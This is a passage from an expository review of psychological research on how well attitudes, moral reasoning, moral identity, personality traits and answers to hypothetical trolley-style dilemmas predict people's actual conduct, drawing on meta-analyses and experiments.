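By the mid-1970s, some reviewers took a milder view than Wicker of the same kind of evidence. *Attitudes and behavior* concluded that most studies found a positive relation, strong enough to suggest that important causes were involved but too weak for researchers to rely on what people say instead of observing what they do.

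Later researchers used meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many studies. The table gives the average correlations that *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* reports from five meta-analyses: Kim and Hunter (1993), Eckes and Six (1994), Kraus (1995), Wallace and colleagues (2005), and Glasman and Albarracín (2006).

| Meta-analysis | Results combined | Participants | Average r |
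|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Hunter | 138 | 90,808 | .47 |
| Eckes and Six | 396 | 156,598 | .39 |
| Kraus | 88 | 22,106 | .38 |
| Wallace and colleagues | 466 | not given | .36 |
| Glasman and Albarracín | 128 | 4,598 | .51 |

(The chapter gives Kraus's average as .38 in one place and .36 in another.)

All five averages exceed the .30 that Wicker said correlations rarely reached, but they aren't directly comparable with his figure. The studies he reviewed mostly used broad attitudes to predict specific acts, while the meta-analyses also included studies that asked about the behavior itself. Glasman and Albarracín, whose average is the highest, included only newly formed attitudes toward unfamiliar things.

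Kim and Hunter's average correlation rose from .47 to .79 after they corrected for unreliable measurement and for the information lost when researchers reduce a graded behavior to yes or no. Eckes and Six corrected only for unreliability, and their average rose from .39 to .49. The uncorrected figures are the appropriate ones for predicting an actual act from an actual questionnaire score.

Even these correlations may overstate how well attitudes predict observed conduct, because several of the meta-analyses found higher correlations when participants reported their own behavior than when researchers observed it. Kraus found higher correlations in later publications, possibly because later researchers relied more on self-reports.

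Two results are especially relevant to morality. Eckes and Six found that attitudes predicted political activism best, and altruism and leisure activities worst. Oswald and colleagues (2013) found an average correlation of only .19 between stated racial attitudes and behavior toward people of other groups. This average comes from just three samples, and its confidence interval includes zero. But so low a correlation is roughly what we would expect from the compatibility principle, since prejudice researchers still mostly use general measures to predict specific acts.

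### Whose attitudes predict their behavior

The averages conceal large differences between studies, and psychologists have identified several conditions under which attitudes predict behavior better.

**Direct experience.** Regan and Fazio (1977) measured how interested people were in five types of puzzle and then watched which ones they chose during 15 minutes of free play. Some participants had tried the puzzles beforehand, and others had only seen descriptions and solved examples. Stated interest correlated at .51 and .54 with two measures of play among those who had tried the puzzles, and at .22 and .20 among those who hadn't. Glasman and Albarracín's meta-analysis gives less clear support for an effect of direct experience, which was no longer significant when they used a statistical model that allows for real differences between studies.

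If the finding holds for moral choices, it is bad news for dilemmas about runaway trolleys, since almost nobody has any experience of them.

A questionnaire can't predict behavior well if people change their minds between answering and acting. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow (1999) asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intentions correlated at .58 with the number of days students reported studying among those whose answers had stayed much the same, and at .08 among those whose answers had changed. Intentions also predict behavior less well as more time passes. In one set of studies of condom use, the correlation between intentions and behavior was .60 after a month and .12 after a year.

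**Accessibility.** An attitude is accessible if it comes to mind quickly, which researchers usually measure by how fast people answer questions about it. Fazio and Williams (1986) asked voters about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale several months before the 1984 presidential election. The answers predicted votes better among people who had responded quickly. However, speed may partly be a sign that an attitude is stable. In an experiment with video games, Doll and Ajzen (1992) found that direct experience made attitudes both more accessible and more stable, and that stability explained the improvement in prediction better than accessibility did.

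**Personal stake.** Sivacek and Crano also asked how much the proposed exam would affect each student. In the third of students with the least at stake, attitudes correlated at .24 to .42 with the single actions. In the third with the most at stake, the correlations were .60 to .74 with the single actions and .82 with the combined scale.

Students who would have to take the exam had a selfish reason to oppose it, so their attitudes and interests agreed. In Corey's study and the honesty tests, the two conflicted, because a student who disapproved of cheating still gained from a better mark. When they conflict, a large stake might make attitudes a worse guide to conduct, so the exam study doesn't show that people follow their moral principles more closely when they have more at stake.

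Conditions like these also limit how useful a questionnaire is in practice. Attitudes may predict behavior well for people with stable opinions but poorly for everyone else, and a researcher may not know which group a given person is in.

### Intentions, and experiments that change them

The question that most closely matches a behavior is whether someone intends to do it. Sheeran (2002) combined earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of .53 between intentions and behavior. Intentions therefore explain about 28% of the variance in behavior, much more than the general moral values that van den Berg and colleagues examined, but still leave most of it unexplained.

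Intentions not to act predict behavior better than intentions to act. According to Sheeran, people who don't intend to use condoms, have a cancer screening or exercise rarely do so, but between 26% and 57% of those who intend to do these things fail to. Linn (1965) found the same asymmetry on a moral question when he asked white female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a black man for various purposes connected with improving race relations. Almost all those who said no went on to sign very few releases, but only about half of those who said they were very willing followed through.

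When society approves of an act, "I wouldn't" is more informative than "I would". More people promise the act than perform it, and among those who promise, answers are also less useful for ranking people by how likely they are to act.

Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that such gaps may arise because doing something is harder than saying it, rather than because people are inconsistent. On this view, people with moderate convictions will say they would do something but not do it, while people with strong convictions will do both. This would explain LaPiere's results, but Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal (2004) found evidence against it. They asked participants to contribute to a scholarship fund, once hypothetically and once with real payment. If Campbell were right, those who agreed only in the hypothetical case should have had less favorable attitudes toward contributing than those who agreed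 both times, but their attitudes were just as favorable.

Some of the gap may have little to do with conviction. People who fail to act on their intentions often say they forgot. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 samples and found that people were considerably more likely to achieve a goal if they had planned when, where and how to act.

These correlations compare people who already have different intentions, so they can't show what would happen if someone's intention changed. Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed participants' intentions. Intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

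The experiments changed behavior by about as much as the correlation in Sheeran's analysis would predict if it were entirely causal. In that case, raising intentions by one standard deviation would raise behavior by .53 standard deviations. The experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, which should have raised behavior by 0.35, and they raised it by 0.36. This effect is equivalent to a correlation of about .18 between being in the experimental group and performing the behavior, which explains only 3% of the variance, against 28% for intentions in Sheeran's analysis. The two percentages differ so much because the 28% reflects the whole range of intentions, from people who would never do something to people who certainly will, while the 3% reflects only the effect of a modest increase in average intention.

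The agreement is closer than the evidence deserves, and it may be partly luck. The correlation probably overstates the influence of intentions, because habit and opportunity affect both what people plan and what they do. Someone who already runs every week will both intend to run next week and do it. An experiment avoids that problem but has others:

- The intervention may change behavior in ways that bypass intention, for example by teaching a skill, which makes intentions look more powerful than they are.
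- Participants may report stronger intentions because they think the experimenter wants them to, which makes intentions look less powerful.
- Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which intentions changed. In some of these, part of the measured change will have been chance, and behavior wouldn't be expected to follow it.

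## Moral reasoning tests and moral trait scales against conduct, 1980 to 2026

Attitude researchers who want to predict one act can write a question about that act. Moral psychologists have usually wanted to predict many kinds of conduct from a broader measure of how a person reasons about right and wrong or how much morality matters to them.

### Moral reasoning

Hartshorne and May had scored children's verdicts against the researchers' own moral ideals. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg avoided this by scoring the reasons people gave. In his best-known story, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Interviewers ask what Heinz should do and why, and use those reasons to place the respondent at one of six stages. A person at stage 2 thinks about what Heinz stands to gain or lose, a person at stage 3 about the expectations of people close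 to him, and a person at the highest stages about principles that would hold in any society.

Kohlberg expected people's stage of moral reasoning to predict their conduct. In 1972 he claimed that people who reason from principles cheat much less than others and are much more likely to resist an authority that tells them to hurt somebody.

Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed studies of how moral reasoning relates to delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behavior. He concluded that the studies seemed on the whole to support Kohlberg's approach, but that the support needed qualifying in each area. On delinquency, for example, 10 of the 15 studies he selected found that delinquents reasoned at lower stages, though this count gives little indication of how strong the link was. In the same year, Kupfersmid and Wonderly's *Moral maturity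 and behavior: Failure to find a link* reached a much more negative conclusion.

The small correlation between moral reasoning and behavior helps reconcile the two verdicts. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* describes the correlations that Blasi catalogued as consistently small. Villegas and Vargas-Trujillo (2015) combined studies of moral reasoning and many kinds of behavior and found an average correlation of .20. A 2014 meta-analysis of responses to ethical dilemmas found the same average. If the true correlation is .20, many small studies will fail to detect it, and a reviewer can honestly reach either verdict. Psychologists call the difference between what people judge right and what they do the judgment-action gap.

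A meta-analysis of 72 studies comparing offenders aged 11 to 20 with other adolescents found a larger average correlation, about .34, between lower moral reasoning and being an offender. But these studies include a much higher share of offenders than an ordinary school does, which makes the link look stronger. If they compared equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders, .34 corresponds to a gap between the groups of about 0.7 standard deviations. In a population where 5% of adolescents are offenders, the same gap would produce a correlation of about .15. Offenders also tend to have less schooling, which may lower their scores for reasons unrelated to morality.

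One reason to expect little more than this is that Kohlberg designed his stories so that people at any stage could choose either side. One person may refuse to steal the drug for fear of prison and another out of respect for law, and people who would steal it may differ just as much in their reasons. A stage score therefore describes how someone argues but doesn't indicate which side they will argue for.

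### Moral identity

To explain the gap between moral judgment and conduct, Blasi proposed in 1983 that people act on a moral judgment when being moral is part of how they see themselves. Moral identity is the degree to which being moral matters to someone's sense of who they are. Some researchers later argued that it was the best available predictor of moral behavior.

The most widely used measure of moral identity is the Self-Importance of Moral Identity Questionnaire (Aquino and Reed, 2002). Respondents read nine words that describe a moral person, such as caring, fair, generous and honest, and picture someone with these qualities. They then rate ten statements about how much they want to have the qualities (internalization) and whether they show them in public, for instance through their hobbies or the organizations they join (symbolization).

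Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, gathered 112 studies with 34,662 participants, dropped one outlier, and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behavior. The correlation was practically the same for helping others (.22), refraining from harming them (.22) and meeting the ethical standards of an organization or profession (.24). The overall average is no higher than the one for moral reasoning, and it is close to .21, the average correlation across meta-analyses in social psychology.

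Their results are most informative where they separate the studies by how researchers measured conduct:

| Measure of conduct | Average r with moral identity |
|---|---|
| Participants' reports of what they had done | .25 |
| Reports by other people who knew them | .25 |
| Participants' statements of what they intended to do | .19 |
| Direct observation | .17 |

Differences this size are only marginally significant. Taken at face value, moral identity explains about 6% of the variance in reported conduct and about 3% in observed conduct. The gap can't be entirely due to people exaggerating both their values and their deeds to look good, because reports by other people, which the participant doesn't control, gave the same correlation of .25 as self-reports. Hertz and Krettenauer offer another explanation, that reports cover many situations over a long time while an observation usually catches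 one act in one setting. On this account, reports have the benefit of averaging over many acts, which the person reporting does in their head. However, the informants may have relied on a general impression of the person, as the teachers in Hartshorne and May's research may have.

The 25 results from unpublished dissertations in the meta-analysis were no smaller than the published ones, and small studies had only a slight tendency to report larger correlations. Hertz and Krettenauer also calculated that it would take 5,066 missing studies with an average effect of zero to make the overall result nonsignificant. This is weak reassurance, because it rules out only a true correlation of zero, which few people would believe anyway, and leaves open whether the correlation is .22 or .15.

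The meta-analysis used behavior rather than intentions when a study reported both, which should lower the average. It also used only the internalization half of the questionnaire when a study reported both halves, which should raise the average because internalization usually predicts better. Results varied a great deal, and sampling error could not explain 82% of the variation between studies. Only ten studies came from countries classed as collectivist, and their average was .14, compared with .23 elsewhere.

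Studies that used reaction times to measure moral identity, or reminded people of it before a task, averaged only .11. The reminder studies test the effect of a brief nudge, while the questionnaire studies compare how people with different long-standing identities behave.

### Moral foundations and the trouble with self-reported criteria

There is much less evidence on how well the Moral Foundations Questionnaire predicts conduct recorded by someone other than the respondent. When Graham and colleagues introduced it, they validated it mostly against other questionnaires and people's feelings about social groups. Many later studies use self-reported criteria, which raises a problem that appears less clearly in the moral identity research.

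Besides a wish to look good, response habits and a wish to seem consistent can inflate the correlation between two scores from the same person, an effect psychologists call shared method variance. Some people tick the ends of every scale. A person who has just rated fairness as extremely relevant to right and wrong may not want to admit, later in the questionnaire, to having underpaid a friend.

A wish to look good can inflate the correlation between people's scores for values and the conduct they report. For example, if that wish accounts for 20% of the variance in each, the two will correlate at .20 even if values and conduct are otherwise unrelated. If the remaining parts also correlate at .20, the overall correlation is .36. If the researcher instead observes conduct without error, the correlation falls to .18.

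Using self-reported behavior as the criterion should therefore make a questionnaire look more predictive than it is. Van den Berg and colleagues reviewed earlier work and ran three studies comparing scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a rival instrument with people's reports of their daily lives, including volunteering and following COVID-19 rules. Even so, the general values predicted these behaviors poorly. Values worded for the context of the behavior did somewhat better, as the compatibility principle implies.

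Kennedy and colleagues (2021) compared the moral questionnaire scores of 2,691 people with 107,798 of their Facebook posts. People's moral concerns were related to the language they used, most clearly for purity and least for fairness. The posts are observed behavior, but they don't show how people otherwise act, and someone who often writes about purity may live like anyone else.

Donations, money-sharing games and cheating tasks would be a harder test, and there are reasons to expect modest results there too. Fairness is ambiguous, which led Atari and colleagues to split it into equality and proportionality. Two people who both give fairness the top rating may still divide earned money differently, because one thinks it fair to split it and the other thinks it fair for the earner to keep it. Several of the foundations also have no bearing on the usual task. Loyalty and authority, for example,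 give a person no particular reason to share $10 with an anonymous stranger.

### Honesty-humility

Some personality researchers ask people about themselves instead of about morality. The HEXACO model describes personality by six broad traits, one of which is honesty-humility, a tendency to be sincere, fair, modest and free of greed. Respondents rate, for example, whether they would be tempted to use counterfeit money if they were sure they would get away with it.

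Heck and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed 16 studies in which 5,002 people had one chance to lie for money. In this kind of task, a participant might toss a coin twice in private and win a payment by reporting two heads. Nobody else sees the coin, so the researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how many did. If everyone were honest, about 25% would report two heads. If 40% report it, then about 15 of the 75 in every 100 who didn't toss two heads lied, which is 20% of the people who could gain by lying.

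The odds of lying fell by almost half with each one-unit rise in honesty-humility (odds ratio 0.53). If people with a given score had a 30% probability of lying, people who scored one unit higher would have a probability of about 19%. Of the other broad traits tested, only agreeableness was associated with lying, and it didn't improve the prediction once honesty-humility was included. The odds ratio isn't directly comparable with the correlations for moral identity, because the method removes the luck of the coin toss to estimate the probability that a person is lying. A correlation between trait scores and the raw reports would be smaller, since many of the people who report a win are honest people who won.

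Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behavior in six economic games, in which participants decide how to divide money or whether to contribute to a shared fund. Across 8 broad and 43 narrow traits, the average correlations with behavior ranged from -.18 to .26. Most of the traits that predicted generous behavior were relevant to something the game let players do, above all exploit another player.

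The best trait scales therefore predict choices in these games about as well as moral identity predicts behavior, and the games are a harder test because players make actual choices in one narrow setting. In the moral identity studies, the correlation with directly observed behavior was .17.

Honesty-humility probably predicts behavior on cheating tasks well because its statements resemble the tasks. One is about passing counterfeit money if nobody could catch you, and the temptation is much the same as in lying about an unobserved coin toss for money. A person can also sincerely believe that dishonesty is wrong while knowing that they are often dishonest, and only a question about themselves reveals this. Dishonest people evidently lied on the questionnaire too little in these studies to destroy the association, perhaps because they had nothing to gain by it. Job applicants would have something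 to gain, so an employer who used the same statements to choose staff couldn't count on them lying so little.

### Batson's coin

The social psychologist Daniel Batson used a private coin toss to see what people do when they have just learned which choice is fair. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports experiments in which each of 80 female undergraduates had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant, who would never know how she decided. One task was pleasant and earned a raffle ticket, and the other was dull and earned nothing.

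When the experimenters said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 women gave themselves the better task. Only one of the 20 said afterwards that this had been the moral choice. In a second experiment, the instructions suggested flipping a coin. Half of the 20 participants did so, and 9 of those 10 still gave themselves the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, there would be only about a 1% chance of nine or more getting the better task. About five should have lost the toss, but only one gave the other person the better task, so about four probably ignored or reinterpreted the result.

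Flipping the coin made people feel better about their choice. Sie (2015), retelling the series in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports that people who took the better task after flipping rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who took it without flipping rated it at 3.56. Labeling the sides of the coin to prevent confusion didn't change the behavior. When there was a mirror in the room, the tasks were assigned fairly after the flip, which Batson and his colleagues attribute to heightened self-awareness.

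Batson calls this moral hypocrisy, a motive to appear moral while still getting the benefit. If researchers had asked participants which way of dividing the tasks was most moral and used the answers to predict their behavior, they would have been wrong about most of them. Measures of personal moral responsibility also failed to predict which participants acted morally, and a later experiment ruled out the possibility that participants who won the toss honestly had masked a real association.

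Sie disputes whether the participants did anything wrong. In her example, two people kneel at the same moment to help with spilled groceries and see an expensive-looking bracelet. It would be awkward for either to grab it, because they are in the same position. If one arrives a moment later, the first has no duty to share the luck. Batson's participants were alone, had no contact with the other person and had been put in charge of the decision, so they might reasonably have felt like the first to arrive. The experimenters introduced the idea that both people deserved an equal chance. Sie thinks that people found this principle persuasive once someone had labeled it moral, although they don't follow it in daily life and don't have to.

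If Sie is right, part of the gap between what people say and what they do comes from the question. Asking people what would be most moral elicits an ideal that they may never have regarded as binding. This applies to any moral questionnaire that asks what is good without asking what the respondent feels obliged to do. Her explanation doesn't account for the people who tossed the coin and disregarded the result, since they had adopted the principle themselves, if only briefly. But there were very few of them, and she notes that the groups in these experiments are often small.

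Later experiments give some support to Batson's reading on a larger scale. *Moral hypocrisy* reports three studies with 256 participants that used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. Participants said one thing and did another, and chose differently when real payments were involved. They were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew what they were doing. Hypocrisy was more common among people who valued conformity. A values scale may thus predict who will fall short of their stated standards, even if it does little to predict who will be generous.

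Concern about reputation can similarly distort moral trait scales. In research described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people who claimed a strong moral character and also worried about their reputation blamed others more harshly than themselves for moral failings.

### Ethics professors

One might expect professional ethicists to have more settled principles than undergraduates and to act on them more. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at American universities. Respondents rated acts such as voting, eating meat and ignoring students' emails from "very morally bad" to "very morally good", and then answered questions about their own behavior. A manuscript of the paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*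 (2011), gives detailed results, and the table shows those for meat and charity.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported never eating it in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated giving 10% of one's income to charity as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
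| Said the typical professor should give nothing | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Reported giving nothing in 2008 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only eight percentage points less likely to report having eaten it at their last evening meal. Within each group, however, those who called eating meat bad were about half as likely as the rest to report having eaten it. The figures were 27% and 52% among ethicists, and 23% and 51% among professors outside philosophy. These gaps correspond to correlations of about .25 and .22.

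The small difference between the groups is roughly what correlations of that size would produce. If changing a professor's view of eating meat from "not bad" to "bad" lowers the chance of a meat dinner by about 28 percentage points, then a group in which the share who condemn it is 41 points higher should eat meat at dinner about 11 points less often. The observed difference was 8 points. The ethicists' views seem to have affected what they ate about as much as other professors' views did, which was not very much.

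How well answers about charity matched reported giving depended on the wording of the question. Respondents' ratings of how good it is to give 10% of one's income did not correlate with the share they reported giving. In the same sitting, the same people also said what percentage the typical professor should give, and those answers correlated with their reported giving at .62 among professors outside philosophy, .46 among other philosophers and .33 among ethicists. Almost everyone can agree that generosity is good, but a percentage can be compared directly with the respondent's own giving. Some of the higher correlation may come from asking about both in one questionnaire, because people who recall giving 3% may be reluctant to say that others should give 10%.

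Schwitzgebel and Rust also had one direct measure of charity. They promised half of the people they invited a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the survey. Ethicists responded at a rate of 59% with or without the promise. The promise raised the response rate of other philosophers from 59% to 67%, although they had reported giving the least.

The researchers made a cleaner comparison of reported and recorded conduct by sending professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students, for example about office hours or declaring a major. Professors who thought it worse to ignore such emails claimed to answer a larger share of them (a correlation of .26), but their views were practically unrelated to the share they did answer. Those who condemned ignoring students replied to 63% of the messages, and the others to 61%. Among 122 professors who claimed to answer every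 student and had received all three messages, only 31% had replied to all of them.

Professors' own estimates of how often they reply to students correlated at only .14 with their replies to three emails. A researcher using only the survey would have concluded that moral attitudes predict how conscientiously professors answer students. Three emails are a noisy measure, so the true association between attitudes and replies is probably above zero. Some professors also later explained that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized.

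Expressed views predicted voting better than any other behavior, but only among ethicists. Ethicists' ratings of voting correlated at .36 with official voting records, compared with .14 among other philosophers and .01 among other professors. The groups ranked in the reverse order for charity, which suggests that much of the difference between them is due to chance. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined all the measures, attitude and behavior correlated at .20 for ethicists, .24 for other philosophers and .16 for other professors, differences well within chance.

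*The Behavior of Ethicists*, a summary of the whole research program, concludes that ethicists behave, on average, indistinguishably from other professors. Schönegger and Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019). Ethicists there didn't hold consistently stricter views than other professors, and on some issues they were more lenient. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists both held stricter views and reported eating accordingly. Reports of diet need some caution, though, because in the American survey, 21% of the professors who said they ate meat at one meal a week had eaten it at their last evening meal, when at most one in seven (14%) should have.

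## First dilemma experiments with real consequences, 2012 to 2017

Schwitzgebel and Rust could email professors who condemned ignoring students and count the replies. Psychologists who study sacrificial dilemmas cannot test behavior so directly, because they cannot put five people in the path of a runaway trolley. For about a decade after 2001, most of this research used only hypothetical stories. Then a few teams replaced the deaths with harms they could arrange in a laboratory, such as electric shocks and lost meals, and compared what some people did with what others said they would do.

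### How the trolley problem reached the laboratory

Philosophers invented trolley problems to work out why it seems permissible to harm one person to save several in some situations and not in others. In Philippa Foot's original version, the driver of the trolley decides. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the decision to a passenger and then to a bystander at a switch, partly because a driver who carries on would be killing five people, while a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. Philosophers cared about such distinctions because they were testing principles, and *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) points out that they left out real-world detail on purpose.

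Some psychologists were using trolley problems by the 1990s. In 1998, O'Neill and Petrinovich reported how people in the United States and Taiwan answered 25 variations. Such dilemmas became far more common in research after Joshua Greene and his colleagues published a brain-imaging study of them in 2001. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane explain in *Moral Dilemmas* that the team wrote stories in which an emotionally upsetting act has good consequences. In one, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and its mother must decide whether to smother it to stop the soldiers from finding and killing everyone. In a comparison story, a new mother considers killing her baby simply because she doesn't want it.

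Greene and his colleagues took people's answers as evidence of two mental processes. In their view, a fast emotional reaction against doing harm leads to the deontological choice, and slower reasoning about outcomes leads to the consequentialist one. They reported that difficult dilemmas activated brain areas associated with conflict, and that doing a second task at the same time slowed people's consequentialist answers but not their deontological ones. On this account, an answer to a trolley problem shows how a person reaches a moral judgment, but not necessarily what the person would do.

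According to *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* (Vives and Caspar, 2025), the theory has largely shaped research on moral thinking since then. Vives and Caspar also note that the first study had only 18 participants, all undergraduates, and that a later reanalysis traced one of the study's main results to unusually fast answers to a few of the stories. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* suggests that the theory survives because researchers routinely call "do something" answers utilitarian and "do nothing" answers deontological, and so accept its assumptions before they look at the data.

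That habit also matters for prediction. People who do nothing may be following a moral rule, hesitating, or avoiding responsibility, and we wouldn't expect them all to behave alike in other situations.

Answers also depend on whether people are asked if an act is acceptable or if they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas, and some answered the first question while others answered the second. Their relationship to the potential victim influenced what they said they would do more than what they found acceptable.

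### Would more realistic stories help?

Bauman and colleagues (2014) questioned the external validity of sacrificial dilemmas, the extent to which findings hold outside the study that produced them, because the dilemmas are unrealistic. The footbridge case, for example, requires the reader to believe that one man's body could stop a train, and the philosopher Frances Kamm devised a case in which five people and one person sit on opposite sides of a giant turntable. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, also cite an argument that people learn to make reliable judgments through feedback, and almost nobody has had feedback on decisions like those in trolley dilemmas.

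The three of them tested the effect of making the story more familiar. They gave each of 1,215 people one of six stories about a man called Peter. In two, he could divert a train, either as a passenger or as someone out for a walk. In the other four, he could press a button during a television game show, as a contestant or as a member of the audience, so that one contestant instead of five lost the prize money.

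Participants found the game show more believable than the train, rating it above 4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for the train. But how believable a person found the story was almost unrelated to how right they thought the act was (r = .06). This counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that people give strange answers because they don't believe the story.

The setting did change how the person's role affected people's answers. More people said that Peter should divert the train if he was a passenger than if he was out for a walk. In the game show, more people said that he should press the button if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant. The researchers then staged a game show in the laboratory and asked people to judge decisions that participants were really making. This time, as in the train story, more people said that the person should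 act if he was directly involved, as a contestant, than if he was in the audience. The person's role no longer affected how right the act seemed.

The differences were small, so some of this switching may be chance. If it isn't, a more lifelike story can move people's answers further from their judgments about real events, and experimenters can't assume that described and real versions of a dilemma will get the same answers, even when both ask only for a judgment.

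### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, studied the conflict between not wanting to harm others and wanting to gain something. They argued that most moral choices in daily life involve this conflict, and that people rarely have to sacrifice one person for five. Their experiment is therefore closer to Batson's than to a trolley problem.

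Twenty people took part in the real version. Each met a supposed fellow volunteer, who was secretly working with the researchers, and felt a mild electric shock to learn what it was like. The participant then received a £20 note and made 20 decisions, each time choosing how much of £1 to spend on weakening a shock the other person was about to receive. Spending the full pound prevented the shock, and spending nothing led to the strongest one. After each decision, the participant watched the other person's hand on a video feed. At the end, the researchers multiplied the remaining money by a random number of up to ten, so a participant could win as much as £200.

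The money was real, but the videos were recordings, and no shocks reached the volunteer during the experiment. The experiment counts as a real-consequence dilemma, a moral choice in which someone actually gains or is harmed, or the participant believes so. The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the setup.

Another 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. Only 7% said they would keep any of the money, and the average amount kept was £1.53. In the real version everyone kept some, and the average was £12.52. When the researchers described the task to 88 others, 74% expected the opposite, that participants would treat the volunteer better if the stakes were real.

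The comparison isn't entirely fair. The short description asked people to choose between paying and keeping the money, while the real version let them pay part of a pound in each of 20 decisions. The average and spread for the description are exactly what we would get if two of the 26 people kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. In the real version, 100% of people kept some of the money, but someone who spent 95p on every decision would count towards that figure. The two groups also believed different things about the study, because the researchers told the real group that it was about economic decisions. So the £11 difference reflects the form of the question as well as whether the money was real.

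A second experiment makes this clearer. FeldmanHall and colleagues ran three more hypothetical versions, each with more context than the last:

| Version | People | 20 separate decisions | Met the volunteer and felt a shock | Money and shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 26 | No | No | Imagined |
| Longer description | 63 | No | No | Imagined |
| Computer task | 18 | Yes | No | Imagined |
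| Near-real task | 15 | Yes | Yes | Imagined |
| Real task | 20 | Yes | Yes | Participants believed both were real |

People kept more money at each step from the short description to the near-real task, and each increase was statistically significant. The near-real and real tasks did not differ significantly, and their averages were almost identical. Groups of 15 and 20 are too small to rule out a gap of about £3 either way, but that would still be much smaller than £11.

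FeldmanHall and colleagues offer two explanations for the first result. The one that fits better is that a bare description leaves people to imagine the situation for themselves, and they then fall back on the rule that one shouldn't hurt others. Ajzen and Fishbein's compatibility principle leads to a similar expectation, since the near-real task matched the real one in nearly every respect except the consequences. The other explanation is that real money overrides the wish not to harm. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in the near-real task had no real money at stake and still kept about as much as people playing for up to £200.

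A short hypothetical question can give a badly wrong estimate of how many people will choose profit, while a more detailed one can give a roughly correct estimate even if everyone knows that it is hypothetical.

Different people did each version of the experiment, so it can't show whether the people who would have promised to pay were the ones who paid most (rank-order prediction). Answers to the short description could hardly have predicted this anyway, because 24 of 26 people gave the same one. This is an extreme case of range restriction, in which answers vary too little to separate generous people from selfish ones.

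### Meals for children in an orphanage

In the shock experiment, participants who kept the money benefited themselves. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, kept the structure of the trolley problem, so participants had nothing to gain and decided only whether to harm one person to spare five. They also avoided deception. They had set aside money for children at an orphanage in northern Uganda, about 30p each, enough for one meal, and participants read short biographies of the children.

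On a computer screen, a ball then rolled slowly toward photographs of five of the children. If it hit them, all five would lose their meals. Participants could click a switch within 11 seconds to send the ball toward the photograph of a single child, who would lose a meal instead. The researchers actually subtracted the lost meals from their donation.

The participants were students and staff at a British university. In a follow-up experiment, other people from the same university read a description of the orphanage task, the standard trolley problem and a game-show version in which the contestants could each lose £100. The table shows the share who harmed one to spare five, or said they would.

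| Version | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Orphanage task, real | 80% | 49% |
| Orphanage task, described | 91% | 73% |
| Train, described | 76% | 64% |
| Game show, described | 64% | 33% |

In both groups, fewer people acted than said they would, but the evidence for a real gap is weaker than it looks. With 45 British participants in one experiment and 55 in the other, a difference of 11 points or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop among Chinese participants, which was larger, but they did the real task in English and read the description in Chinese. The real task also had an 11-second limit, and anyone who hadn't clicked by then counted as refusing. Gold and colleagues mention all of this, and that carrying out such a decision may be more unpleasant than people imagine.

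Responses to the descriptions did correctly predict that British participants would be more likely to act than Chinese ones. The difference was 18 percentage points in the descriptions and 31 in the real task. So answers to a hypothetical dilemma can be wrong about how many people will act and still correctly predict which of two groups will act more often. This doesn't show that they can predict which people within a group are more likely to act.

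After the real decision, participants rated how right or wrong it was to click the switch. Leaving out neutral ratings, 70% of the British and 48% of the Chinese participants called it right, close to the shares who clicked. The researchers found no significant difference between the ratings and the decisions. But their test only compares the number of people who called clicking right but didn't click with the number who clicked but called it wrong. If each group had 20 people, the totals would match, as in Town B in the invented wallet example, and the test would find no difference, although 40 people had acted against their own judgment.

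In written answers about the described orphanage task, 31% of British participants said that clicking the switch would be morally wrong, but 91% said they would click it, so at least 12 of the 55 expected to do something they called morally wrong. Participants also gave different reasons for not acting. Of the 13 British participants who wouldn't divert the train, six mentioned responsibility, while five of the 16 Chinese participants who wouldn't divert it mentioned destiny, fate or nature. The usual scoring would label all of these answers deontological.

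### Clicking a switch or dragging a child's photograph

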